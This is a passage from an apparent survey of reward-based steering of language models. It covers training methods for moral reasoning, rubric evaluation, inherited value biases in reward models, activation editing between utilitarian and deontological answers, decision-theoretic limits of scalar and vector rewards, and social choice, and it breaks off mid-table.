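The experiments compared five training methods to test whether moral reasoning needs one that preserves variety. PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ and DAPO, which modifies GRPO's clipping and sampling, all maximise the reward. The fifth method, FlowRL, trains the model toward probabilities that depend only on the reward. In the notation used here, its target is exp(r/β)/Z, the reward-tilted distribution without the base model's probabilities. Two answers with equal rewards should therefore become equally likely, even if the base model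 strongly favoured one.

The table gives the average score of a single answer, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Method | Practical dilemmas, Qwen2.5 7B | Practical dilemmas, Llama 3.1 8B | Named theories, Qwen2.5 7B | Named theories, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
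| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Every method raised the score, and DAPO raised it most. Zhang and colleagues conclude that alignment does not inherently require algorithms that preserve diversity.

### Whether moral reasoning needs variety

The scores only weakly support that conclusion. FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in every column, so methods that maximise reward have no general advantage here. DAPO and GRPO both maximise reward, yet their scores differ more in every column than those of DAPO and FlowRL, so the details of each algorithm seem to matter more than whether it is designed to encourage variety.

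Average reward is also the wrong test of a method designed for variety. FlowRL leaves some probability on answers that score slightly below the best, so its average should be lower than a perfect maximiser's even when it works as intended.

Zhang and colleagues offer more direct evidence with a map of high-scoring answers arranged by similarity of meaning. In the six cases they show, answers to mathematics problems formed several separate clusters, while answers to moral dilemmas gathered around one. But the map includes only answers the models happened to write, and other positions might score equally well if someone argued for them. The rubric may also favour compromise, since an answer that mentions considerations on both sides can satisfy more criteria than one that argues firmly for one side.

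Their own case study is consistent with this. In it, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for praising a poorly made dress. The paper prints six answers, two each from models trained with DAPO, REINFORCE++ and FlowRL. All six list the pros and cons of two options, then recommend writing an honest but constructive review and speaking privately to the brand. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the answers lack the pluralism one might expect from this dilemma.

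That may be good advice for the blogger, but on euthanasia or children's duties to ageing parents, the same convergence would hide real disagreement. The study shows that raising this rubric score does not require a method built for variety. To find out which moral positions remain after training, researchers would have to sample many answers to each dilemma before and after training, group them by recommendation, and compare the proportions.

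### What the rubric score measures

It is also unclear how much of a higher rubric score reflects better moral reasoning. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models write a rubric for each dilemma, as philosophers had done. On 100 cases, rubrics by Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89 per cent of what the human rubrics contained, while its ordinary answers scored 71 per cent. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 83 and 58 per cent. Models can evidently name many considerations that they leave out of an ordinary answer.

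Some of the improvement that Zhang and colleagues measured may therefore come from training the model to write down considerations it could already list. But the test of the models' rubrics was probably lenient, because a 3-billion-parameter model scored 81 per cent, close to the frontier models. A long list has many chances to match a criterion, and a model can write one without weighing the items or reaching a decision.

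Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the human rubrics broke MoReBench's requirement that rubrics be general. Rewriting those rubrics to be general raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, without any change to the answers. This increase is more than half the gain that DAPO produced on practical dilemmas with Qwen, although the two studies calculate scores differently.

### Rewarding the better argument

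Rewarding a model for good arguments requires no list of criteria for each dilemma, and a model that argues well might also judge well. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested this idea at Google DeepMind with a small Gemma 4 model in *Consistency Is Not Validity*.

The experiment used 156 dilemmas from classic literature. A logic solver checked that, as encoded, either of the two conflicting duties in each dilemma could be fulfilled, but not both, which ruled out easy compromises. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. It then judged all 28 pairs of arguments itself, in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The results of these comparisons, with a deduction for length, became the reward.

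The judge agreed reasonably well with people. On pairs of arguments that people had already rated, it chose the one they preferred 78.5 per cent of the time, excluding the third of pairs on which it gave no consistent verdict. Tests on new material gave the following results.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
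| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model's answers became more decisive and consistent, but its moral judgment did not improve on any of the last three measures. When two people in a quarrel each told their side, its answers still agreed with both nearly half the time.

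The style changed most. The model's answers contained more words such as "must" and "should" and fewer such as "because" and "though". Words of obligation had the strongest association with the reward of all the stylistic features measured. Words such as "may" and "might" also became more common, so the answers were not simply more dogmatic. Training also affected the judge, which was the same network as the model. Its agreement with people held steady on the pairs it could decide, but the share it left undecided rose from 33.5 to 47.3 per cent.

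Four worked examples in the prompt, without any training, did better on some of these measures. They cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order to 2.1 per cent and siding with the narrator to 26.8 per cent. But they raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29 per cent, so one measure of moral judgment can improve while another gets much worse. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues could detect this because they tested several qualities that the reward did not include.

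### The values already in reward models

Most reward models are trained to predict general preferences, with no explicit moral target, but they still score some values higher than others. To show this, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Scoring every token is feasible because a vocabulary has only about 128,000 to 256,000 of them.

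Two reward models from the same developer gave different rankings. One, built on Google's Gemma 2, put variants of "love" at the top, along with "wonder" and "hope". The other, built on Meta's Llama 3.2, put "freedom" first and ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

The lowest-scoring tokens were more troubling. "Homosexuals" was among them for the Llama-based model, next to fragments of computer code, and "blacks" was near the bottom for the Gemma-based one, among slurs and words for violent crimes. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear unusually often in the unsafe answers that raters reject, so training lowers the names' scores. The raters may well have been rejecting bigotry, but a comparison records only which answer they rejected, so a reward model can learn to penalize the names instead.

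Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with a website where more than 12,000 people had ranked things, people and ideas in pairs. The average rank correlation was 0.29, so a reward model and the website's users put a pair in the same order about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Two reward models agreed with each other about 78 per cent of the time. The website's users were not a representative sample, and reward models learn mainly from full-length answers, so one-word answers are an unusual test. Still, strong steering pushes toward the highest-scoring text, however unusual, and these searches show which answers get the most extreme scores.

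### Leanings inherited from the base model

The difference between "love" and "freedom" comes largely from the language models that developers build reward models from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared how reward models ranked words that psychologists associate with "agency", such as success and skill, and with "communion", such as love and friendship. They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the greatest or best thing and half for the worst. On the positive versions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative versions, which is consistent with the same leanings. The differences were of medium size.

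The same split appeared in the Llama and Gemma language models before reward-model training. It held in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and generally grew with model size.

They trained new reward models on both bases with identical data and settings to see whether preference data could remove the difference. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed early in training, but with about 77,000 comparisons it levelled off without closing. Reducing it substantially took about 100,000 or more. Even then, reward models built on Qwen, a third family, differed from those built on the other two. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

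This matters because the reward-tilted distribution combines the base model's probabilities with the reward. If a developer builds the policy and the reward model on the same model family, both favour the same values. The KL penalty then keeps the policy close to a base model that already favours those values, and the reward pushes it further towards them. The people who supplied the comparisons chose neither effect.

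### Secular values, and style over values

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined whether reward models can follow a particular user's values. They combined 18 sets of values taken from World Values Survey respondents with 16 combinations of style preferences, such as long or short and warm or cold. For each resulting profile, two trained reward models and four language models acting as judges had to choose which of two answers the user would prefer.

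With no profile to follow, the models tended to choose secular answers, which gave God little importance, expressed little national pride and placed less weight on authority. They also leaned moderately toward self-expression over economic and physical security. These defaults match the secular, self-expressive group, which made up 29 per cent of the roughly 94,000 survey respondents. A larger group, 41 per cent, was traditional and put security first.

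A full profile contained about 200 statements of value and four of style. With it, the best model chose correctly about 75 per cent of the time. Given only the relevant statements, the best models exceeded 99 per cent, partly because Ghate and colleagues had kept only the conversations on which GPT-4.1 succeeded with exactly that information. The drop to 75 per cent still shows how much harder the task becomes when a model must work out which of a person's values bear on the question.

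In another test, the models chose between an answer that matched the user's values but not their preferred style and one that matched the style but not the values. They chose the answer with the right style more often, by about 33 percentage points on average. They still favored style when the profile contained equal numbers of value and style statements. The profile didn't indicate which mattered more, so these choices were not strictly errors. But a religious user who likes short answers would presumably rather read a long answer that respects their faith than a short one that dismisses it.

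GPT-4o wrote all the answers, and the benchmark assumes that people's preferences follow consistently from their survey responses. Real users are less consistent, so the 75 per cent figure may be too high.

### Setting a balance between two ethical theories

A reward pushes a model toward more of whatever the reward measures. Someone may instead want a set balance, such as 60 per cent utilitarian answers and 40 per cent deontological ones. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, aim for such a balance by editing a model's internal activations as it writes, without a reward or retraining.

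They first look for layers where the same components carry information about both theories but pass it on to partly different units. Blocking the route to the units for one theory pushes the model toward the other. In Llama 2 7B, the utilitarian share was 62 per cent in the unedited model, 84 per cent with the deontological route blocked and 20 per cent with the utilitarian route blocked.

For finer control, they compare the activations under these two conditions and extract a direction for each theory, u for utilitarianism and d for deontology. If h is the model's hidden state, k is a scaling constant, and α and 1 − α are the desired utilitarian and deontological shares, the edited state must satisfy

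k · (d − u) · h = log[ (1 − α) / α ].

The right-hand side is 0 for equal shares and log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, for an 80 per cent utilitarian share. The method makes the smallest change to h that satisfies the equation, which is to move h along the line d − u. It repeats this for every token at each chosen layer.

The table compares the edits with simply stating the desired weights in the prompt, on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

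| Target utilitarian share | Llama 2, edited | Llama 2, prompted | Vicuna, edited | Vicuna, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 83% | 99% | 94% | 100% |
| 60% | 62% | 76% | 57% | 99% |
| 50% | 51% | 37% | 52% | 89% |
| 40% | 41% | 10% | 42% | 75% |
| 20% | 17% | 0% | 16% | 23% |
| 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The edits track the target closely on Llama 2 and fairly well on Vicuna, which first needed an extra step to push it toward the favoured theory. Both are old models with 7 billion parameters, and a current model might follow the prompt much better. The edits mostly preserved general abilities, but Vicuna and a third model got noticeably worse when the target was close to zero.

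The measured share, however, depends on which theory the model names. Each answer begins "From a", and Yuan and colleagues compare the probabilities that the next token starts "utilitarianism" or "deontology". To check whether the reasoning matched the named theory, they asked people to read 100 answers from each model. It matched in 81 per cent of cases for Llama 2 and 85 per cent for Vicuna.

The measure also excluded answers that discussed both theories. A setting of 60 per cent therefore means about six answers in ten argue from consequences and the other four from duty. Many people facing a hard decision would want a single answer that weighs the two theories against each other, but the setting does not control how an answer weighs them.

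## Which preferences a single number can represent

A requirement that 60 per cent of answers be utilitarian, or that biographies be split evenly between women and men, applies to the whole mix of texts. A reward that scores each text separately seems unable to express it. A single number can easily represent other preferences, including some that seem too subtle to quantify. Decision theory gives exact conditions for when a single number can represent a preference, whether or not any program could learn that number in practice.

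### Rankings of finitely many texts

Suppose someone can compare any two texts in a finite set, judging that one is better or that they are equally good, and the judgments never form a cycle. Let each text's reward be the number of texts it beats. If A is better than B, then A beats B and everything B beats, so A's reward is higher. If they are equally good, they beat the same texts and get the same reward. The rewards therefore reproduce the whole ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) states this standard result for any finite set of items.

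A reward can represent a person's ranking of texts even if the reasons behind it are complicated. For example, someone may value mercy only when the offender is sorry, and bluntness only between friends. Each text gets its own number, so the ranking need not follow any formula. The complexity of morality may still make the reward hard to learn.

A ranking fixes only the order of the rewards, but the reward-tilted distribution also depends on the gaps between them. *ResponseRank* (2025) draws on a theorem by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet about people who can also rank these gaps, judging for instance that they prefer A to B more strongly than C to D. Under some further assumptions, these judgments determine the reward except for its zero point, which does not affect steering, and its unit, which can be offset by adjusting β. *ResponseRank* infers the order of the gaps from response times,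 assuming that people decide faster when their preference is stronger.

### Cycles

If a person prefers text A to B, B to C and C to A, the reward would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. When the three preferences are equally strong, a fitted Bradley–Terry model gives all three texts the same reward, as if the person were indifferent.

Group votes can produce cycles even when every voter is consistent, and so can the repeated choices of one language model. Chawla and colleagues had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in pairs on each of four tasks, one of which was a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

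Random error around a single ranking might explain such a cycle, so Chawla and colleagues tested that explanation. Suppose each item has one hidden score, and independent noise of the same kind is added to every score. If a model picks A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, it must then pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule by more than would be expected by chance, even when asked which of two cities had more people.

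A mixture of several consistent rankings, with each answer drawn from one of them, often predicted the choices better. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The 4.9 estimate is uncertain because the fitting method became less reliable at five rankings when tested on artificial data. If a model does answer from several rankings, a single reward fitted to its verdicts averages over rankings that disagree.

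### Options that nobody can rank

Suppose a user asks whether to leave a job abroad to care for an ageing parent. Reply A recommends going home, and reply B recommends staying and paying for care. A reader may judge that neither is better. To test whether the reader considers them equally good, we can improve A slightly by adding a carers' helpline number, and call the result A+. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B. A reader who prefers A+ to A but still can't rank A+ against B regards A and B as *incomparable*.

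No reward fits these judgments. To fit them, a reward would have to be higher for one text than for another exactly when the reader thought the first text better.

1. Neither A nor B is better, so r(A) = r(B).
2. A+ is better than A, so r(A+) > r(A).
3. Therefore r(A+) > r(B), which would make A+ better than B. The reader denies this.

A weaker requirement is that the reward score the preferred text higher whenever the reader has a preference. Some reward always meets this requirement if there are finitely many texts and the reader's preferences contain no cycles. Here, the values r(A) = 0, r(A+) = 0.5 and r(B) = 1 meet it. But they also rank B above A+, a judgment the reader never made, and at β = 0.1 steering would multiply the odds of B against A+ by e⁵, or about 148.

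Most preference datasets don't record when raters find two options incomparable, because raters have to choose one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person who must choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a system that learns from the choices, since the person may choose differently on different occasions. For example, suppose raters prefer A+ to A 99 per cent of the time but split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards predict 81 per cent for A+ over A and 68 per cent for A+ over B, and more data of the same kind would not correct either figure.

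Replacing the raters with a language model may not help. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models some preferences among single items, then asked them to compare bundles of items. The preferences didn't determine which bundle ranked higher, so the right answer was "can't decide". In the reported tests, OSS-120B never gave that answer and always ranked the bundles lexicographically, as if a better top item outweighed everything else.

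### One value with absolute priority

Some people hold that kindness should count only between texts that are equally honest. If honesty is 0 or 1 and kindness is a whole number from 0 to 9, the reward

r = M · honesty + kindness

ranks every text correctly for any M above 9. With M = 10, an honest text with no kindness scores 10 and the kindest dishonest text scores 9.

Representing preferences with a single number becomes difficult when the choice is between models. A model draws its texts at random, so choosing a model means choosing a gamble over texts. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences among gambles match the expected value of some number exactly when those preferences meet four conditions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out these conditions.

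- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: A is at least as good as B exactly when "A with probability p, otherwise C" is at least as good as "B with probability p, otherwise C".
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

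The number exists if and only if all four conditions hold, and it is unique except for its zero point and unit. Completeness fails when two options cannot be compared, and Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of justice and mercy as an example.

Absolute priority violates continuity. Let A be honest and kind, B honest and unkind, and C dishonest and kind. Someone who gives honesty absolute priority prefers B to any gamble with even a tiny chance of C, but prefers a guaranteed A to B. No gamble between A and C is therefore exactly as good as B, though continuity requires that one exist.

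Under the coded reward, however, such a gamble exists. The rewards of A, B and C are M + 9, M and 9, so a gamble between A and C has the same expected reward as B when the chance of C is 9/M. With M = 10, that chance is 90 per cent, so a model that lies kindly 89 times in 100 and is otherwise honest and kind has a higher expected reward than one that is always honest and unkind. With M = 1,000, the break-even chance falls to 0.9 per cent, and it stays above zero for any finite M.

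A KL penalty also prevents any finite reward from ruling out a text completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with finite rewards, the penalised optimum gives some probability to every option the base model allows. It presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse, which overstates the result because that probability can be negligible. For absolute prohibitions, Korbak and colleagues suggest a filter that sets the base probability of forbidden texts to 0 and rescales the rest. This amounts to giving forbidden texts a reward of minus infinity.

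Another option is to drop the continuity axiom and represent preferences with an ordered list of numbers, comparing the second numbers only when the first are tied. Melvin Hausner extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in this way in 1953. Benavoli and colleagues favour such lists for instructions that must override a task, and note that many ethical theories contain similar priorities.

If honesty and kindness can take any value between 0 and 1, no single number can represent a preference that gives honesty absolute priority over kindness, even without gambles. Gérard Debreu showed this in 1954. If such a number, or reward, existed, the rewards of the least kind and the kindest options at each level of honesty would mark the ends of an interval. Intervals for different levels could not overlap, because every more honest option ranks above every less honest one. Each interval would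 contain a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of honesty. That is impossible, because the levels of honesty cannot all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as the fractions can.

A single number can represent any ranking of texts of bounded length, because there are only finitely many such texts. Debreu's result rules out such a number for ranking models by average honesty, with ties broken by average kindness, since these averages vary continuously.

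### Requirements on the mix of outputs

Someone who wants half of a model's biographies to be about women prefers an even mix to a model that writes only about women or only about men. This preference violates independence. Suppose "always women" is at least as good as "always men". Independence requires this ranking to hold after we mix each option equally with "always women", so "always women" must be at least as good as the even mix. The same argument applies with the roles reversed.

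Expected reward cannot represent this preference either. The even mix's expected reward is the average of the two one-sided models' expected rewards, so it can never be higher than both. For the same reason, when no penalty applies, a model can always maximise expected reward by producing a single text every time.

The KL penalty changes this, because it depends on the whole distribution. Let t be any target distribution that gives probability only to texts the base model can produce. Choose the reward

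r(y) = β · log[ t(y) / π₀(y) ].

Then exp(r/β) equals t/π₀, and multiplying it by π₀ gives t, so the optimum of the penalised objective is exactly the target. This applies the inversion behind DPO to a distribution that the designer chooses.

The biography model described earlier wrote about women 7.4 per cent of the time. For it to write about women and men equally often, the reward for each biography of a woman must be 2.53β higher than the reward for each biography of a man.

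Substituting this reward into the objective shows what it does:

J(π) = −β · KL(π‖t).

The base model has cancelled out, and the only remaining goal is to match t. The number attached to each text now measures how much more often the text should appear than it currently does, rather than how good it is, so two equally good biographies can have very different rewards. Raters who compare single texts cannot supply this number, because their choices don't indicate the desired mix.

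Korbak and colleagues point out that one can write the penalised objective as a plain expected reward only if that reward includes the current policy's own probability for each text. They therefore doubt that reward maximisation is the right description of the method. They think it works because it moves the model toward a target distribution.

The construction is also fragile in practice, because the designer must know how often the base model produces each kind of text and must recalculate the rewards whenever the base model or β changes. Sinha and colleagues warn that a KL penalty prevents collapse only with careful tuning, and this construction requires exact tuning. If the designer sets the rewards for one value of β and then trains with half that value, the share of women rises to 93 per cent instead of the intended 50.

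At a small β, even a slight error in a reward also distorts the mix of texts. If the target excludes some texts completely, their rewards must be minus infinity, so the designer also needs a filter. Training may still miss the target, as it did when Khalifa and colleagues aimed for an even split. Training with the forward divergence makes the model less likely to omit texts that the target includes, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* points out that this requires samples from the target, which are usually unavailable.

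### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning often goes beyond scoring a finished text and assumes the *reward hypothesis*, stated by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward received step by step. Bowling and colleagues worked out when this is true and formalised their main theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

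They consider an agent that repeatedly observes and acts, and someone who has preferences among gambles over the resulting histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy the four conditions above and a fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*. Under the fifth condition, putting the same step s in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(s), between 0 and 1, that depends only on s. The value u of a history then satisfies

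u(s followed by h) = r(s) + γ(s) · u(h).

If the reward may depend on the entire history, von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions are enough. At each step, the agent's reward is the change in the value of the history so far, and these rewards add up to the value of the whole history. Bowling and colleagues object that computing such a reward requires a complete memory of the past, but for a written reply the reward model takes the whole text as input anyway. A reward on complete texts therefore needs only the four conditions, and ranking finitely many texts needs only completeness and transitivity.

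### Counterexamples that depend on separate steps

Several well-known results about the limits of reward concern rewards that depend on only one step at a time. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether such a reward can make a chosen set of behaviours optimal and all others worse. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. No reward based only on the agent's current position and move can express this.

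A step-by-step reward that ignores earlier sentences cannot represent some preferences about whole replies. Suppose a reader accepts a two-sentence reply if both sentences are formal or both are informal, but not if it mixes the two. This kind of reward scores each sentence separately and adds the scores. The two matching replies together contain the same four sentences as the two mixed replies, so both pairs have the same total. If both matching replies earn the maximum, both mixed replies must earn it too. A reward on the whole text can give 1 to a matching reply and 0 to a mixed one. A step-by-step reward can do the same if its score for the second sentence can depend on the first.

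Abel and colleagues estimated how often these failures occur. They drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward existed for each set. In nearly every setting, no reward existed for some of the sets. Failures became more common as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that there is none.

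Another of their counterexamples also applies to whole texts. Two policies may differ only in what they would do in a situation neither ever reaches. For example, two language models could differ only in what they would write after an opening neither ever uses. Their outputs are identical, so no reward on outputs can favour one over the other. Bowling and colleagues exclude preferences between such policies by assumption, but someone who cares about a model's hidden dispositions may well have them.

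### Averages and single texts

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study goals that combine several rewards. They prove that if a single step-by-step reward ranks all policies as the combined goal does, the goal must be equivalent to a fixed weighted sum of the separate rewards. Except in trivial cases, a single step-by-step reward therefore cannot represent goals that give one reward priority, maximise the lowest reward, count how many rewards reach a threshold, or maximise one reward subject to a minimum for another.

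They require the reward to rank every policy correctly, not just the best one, because training rarely finds the best. A suitable reward always exists if the only aim is to make one chosen policy optimal and that policy always takes the same action in the same state.

In these results, the rules apply to averages over everything a policy does. Suppose text A scores 1 for honesty and 0 for kindness, and text B scores 0 for honesty and 1 for kindness. A model that writes each text half the time averages 0.5 on both, so its lower average is 0.5. A model that writes only A or only B has a lower average of 0. Maximising the lower average therefore favours the mixed model, but no expected reward can rank it above both the model that writes only A and the model that writes only B, even if the reward scores whole texts.

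A single number can represent the same rules when they apply to each text separately. If honesty h and kindness k are each scored in whole numbers from 0 to 9, a whole-text reward can express each rule as follows.

| Rule for each text | Reward |
|---|---|
| Honesty first, then kindness | 10h + k |
| Maximise the lower score | the smaller of h and k |
| Meet as many thresholds as possible | the number of thresholds met |
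| Maximise kindness once honesty reaches c | 10 + k if h is at least c, otherwise h |

Many moral requirements concern each text. A user who receives a cruel reply gains nothing from the kindness of the average reply.

Skalse and Abate also examine aversion to risk, using the example of someone who prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Taking the square root of each total captures this preference, since √5 is about 2.24 and the gamble's average becomes half of √11, or about 1.66. Rewards added up step by step generally cannot reproduce this, because the square root of a sum differs from the sum of the square roots.

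They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state, but consider it unimportant because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment. Writing a single reply fits this exception, since each unfinished text has one history and the effect of adding a token is known. Their objection is stronger for a model that browses websites or negotiates with people, because the designer cannot list in advance how the websites or people will respond.

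That difference also affects what they call *modal* goals, which concern what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". An ordinary reward can express such a goal for any one known environment, but no single reward can express a nontrivial modal goal in every environment.

### Whether reward is enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising a single-number reward could give rise to all the abilities associated with intelligence. They wrote that such a reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and attitudes to risk, and they regarded methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases.

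Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They also object that weighted sums can never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose three texts score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for honesty and kindness. With any weights that add up to 1, the balanced text gets a total of 4 and at least one of the others gets 5 or more, so no weighted sum selects the balanced text.

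This is a good objection to weighted sums, but not to single numbers in general. The smaller of a text's two scores is also a single number, and ranking texts by it puts the balanced text first. Vamplew and colleagues add that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering. That is true in Debreu's continuous case, but a single number can represent a lexicographic ordering of finitely many texts.

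Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that one signal could not combine an animal's many drives, because pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. But different timescales do not by themselves rule out a single number, because its value could depend on how hungry or injured the animal is at each moment.

Vamplew and colleagues' argument about changing goals is more persuasive. A total of 12 could come from scores of 6 and 6 or of 11 and 1, and an agent that sees only the total cannot tell which. An agent that learned about each score separately can adapt quickly if its users later decide that kindness should count for less. It has this advantage even when a single number represents their current preferences perfectly. Vamplew and colleagues also consider it safer to keep the scores separate.

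### Vector rewards

A *vector reward* is a list of numbers, such as one for honesty and one for kindness. One text *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every number and higher on at least one. If "better" means "dominates", a vector reward can represent incomparable texts. For example, if text A scores (2, 0), A+ scores (3, 0) and B scores (0, 2), then A+ is better than A, but neither is better or worse than B.

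Dominance alone usually leaves several candidates, and a program that must return one text needs a further rule. Take four replies with these scores.

| Reply | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 2 |
| Q | 6 | 5 |
| R | 3 | 9 |
| S | 5 | 4 |

Q dominates S, so no sensible rule selects S. Weighting the scores equally selects R, giving honesty priority selects P, and choosing the most honest reply with a kindness score of at least 4 selects Q. Keeping the scores as a vector shows where honesty and kindness conflict, but someone still has to choose the rule, and that choice is a moral judgment when the scores measure moral qualities.

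Vector rewards can express some goals that a single step-by-step reward cannot. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) uses an example from Abel and colleagues in which an agent should take a different action in each of two states. Miura gives the first action a reward of (0, 0) and the second (1, −1), then requires the two components to total at least 2 and −8, respectively. The first component's total must therefore lie between 2 and 8. Only the acceptable policies meet this requirement, because the others either never take the second action or always take it.

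Miura also proves that vectors with thresholds can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones if and only if no unacceptable policy behaves, on average, like a mixture of acceptable ones. Suppose a publisher accepts a model that always writes formally or one that always writes informally, but not one that switches between the two from text to text. The switching model's averages lie between those of the two acceptable models, so it meets every threshold that both of them meet, no matter how many scores are added.

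*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating a goal, including vector rewards, logical formulas and objectives with a penalty on the policy. It concludes that none is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise. For instance, penalised objectives and logical formulas can each express some goals that the other cannot.

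It may still be possible to train a policy toward a goal that no single reward can express. Skalse and Abate point out that if a smooth formula combines the averages of several rewards, a program can compute the formula's gradient and use it to improve the policy directly. For example, the formula could be a smooth version of "maximise the lowest average".

### Letting raters answer "incomparable"

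Learning a vector reward from people requires data that show where their values conflict. Developers commonly discard a comparison when the rater cannot decide. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) keep these comparisons by letting raters give one of four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable.

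The model extends Bradley–Terry. With two objectives, let d₁ and d₂ be the first option's lead on each objective. The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | (d₁ + d₂)/2 |
| Second is better | −(d₁ + d₂)/2 |
| Equally good | a |
| Incomparable | b + c · \|d₁ − d₂\|/√2 |

The constants a and b set how readily the rater gives the last two answers, and c sets the sensitivity to conflict. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the model predicts "first is better" 84 per cent of the time when the first option leads by 3 on both objectives. When that option leads by 3 on one and trails by 3 on the other, the model predicts "incomparable" 94 per cent of the time.

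The extra answer makes learning harder. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the reward difference, which helps an optimiser avoid stopping at a solution that is only locally best. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats conflict sensibly has this convexity for all four answers. The guaranteed accuracy also worsens as "incomparable" answers become more common.

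The answers also do not fully determine the objectives. With two objectives, the answers determine their sum, but not which objective is which or how large the conflicts between them are. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives predict the same answers. A designer therefore could not be sure that one learned score measures honesty and another kindness.

Drago and colleagues assume that the designer knows the number of objectives. Finding the smallest number that fits a given set of judgments is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They illustrate the method on a small grid world, so its value for language models is untested. Raters may also answer "incomparable" because a question is ambiguous or they lack information, and the method would treat those answers as conflicts between values.

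## Combining many people's judgments into one reward

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons pooled from many raters. Fitting a single reward to the pool settles every disagreement among the raters, so the fitting procedure works as a voting rule, even if no one chose it for that purpose. Researchers can use *social choice theory*, the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into a group decision, to identify the rule and its known weaknesses.

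### A vote on three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes five people who rank three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. The table shows how many people prefer the colour in each row to the colour in each column.

| | Red | Blue | Green | Total wins |
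|---|---|---|---|---|
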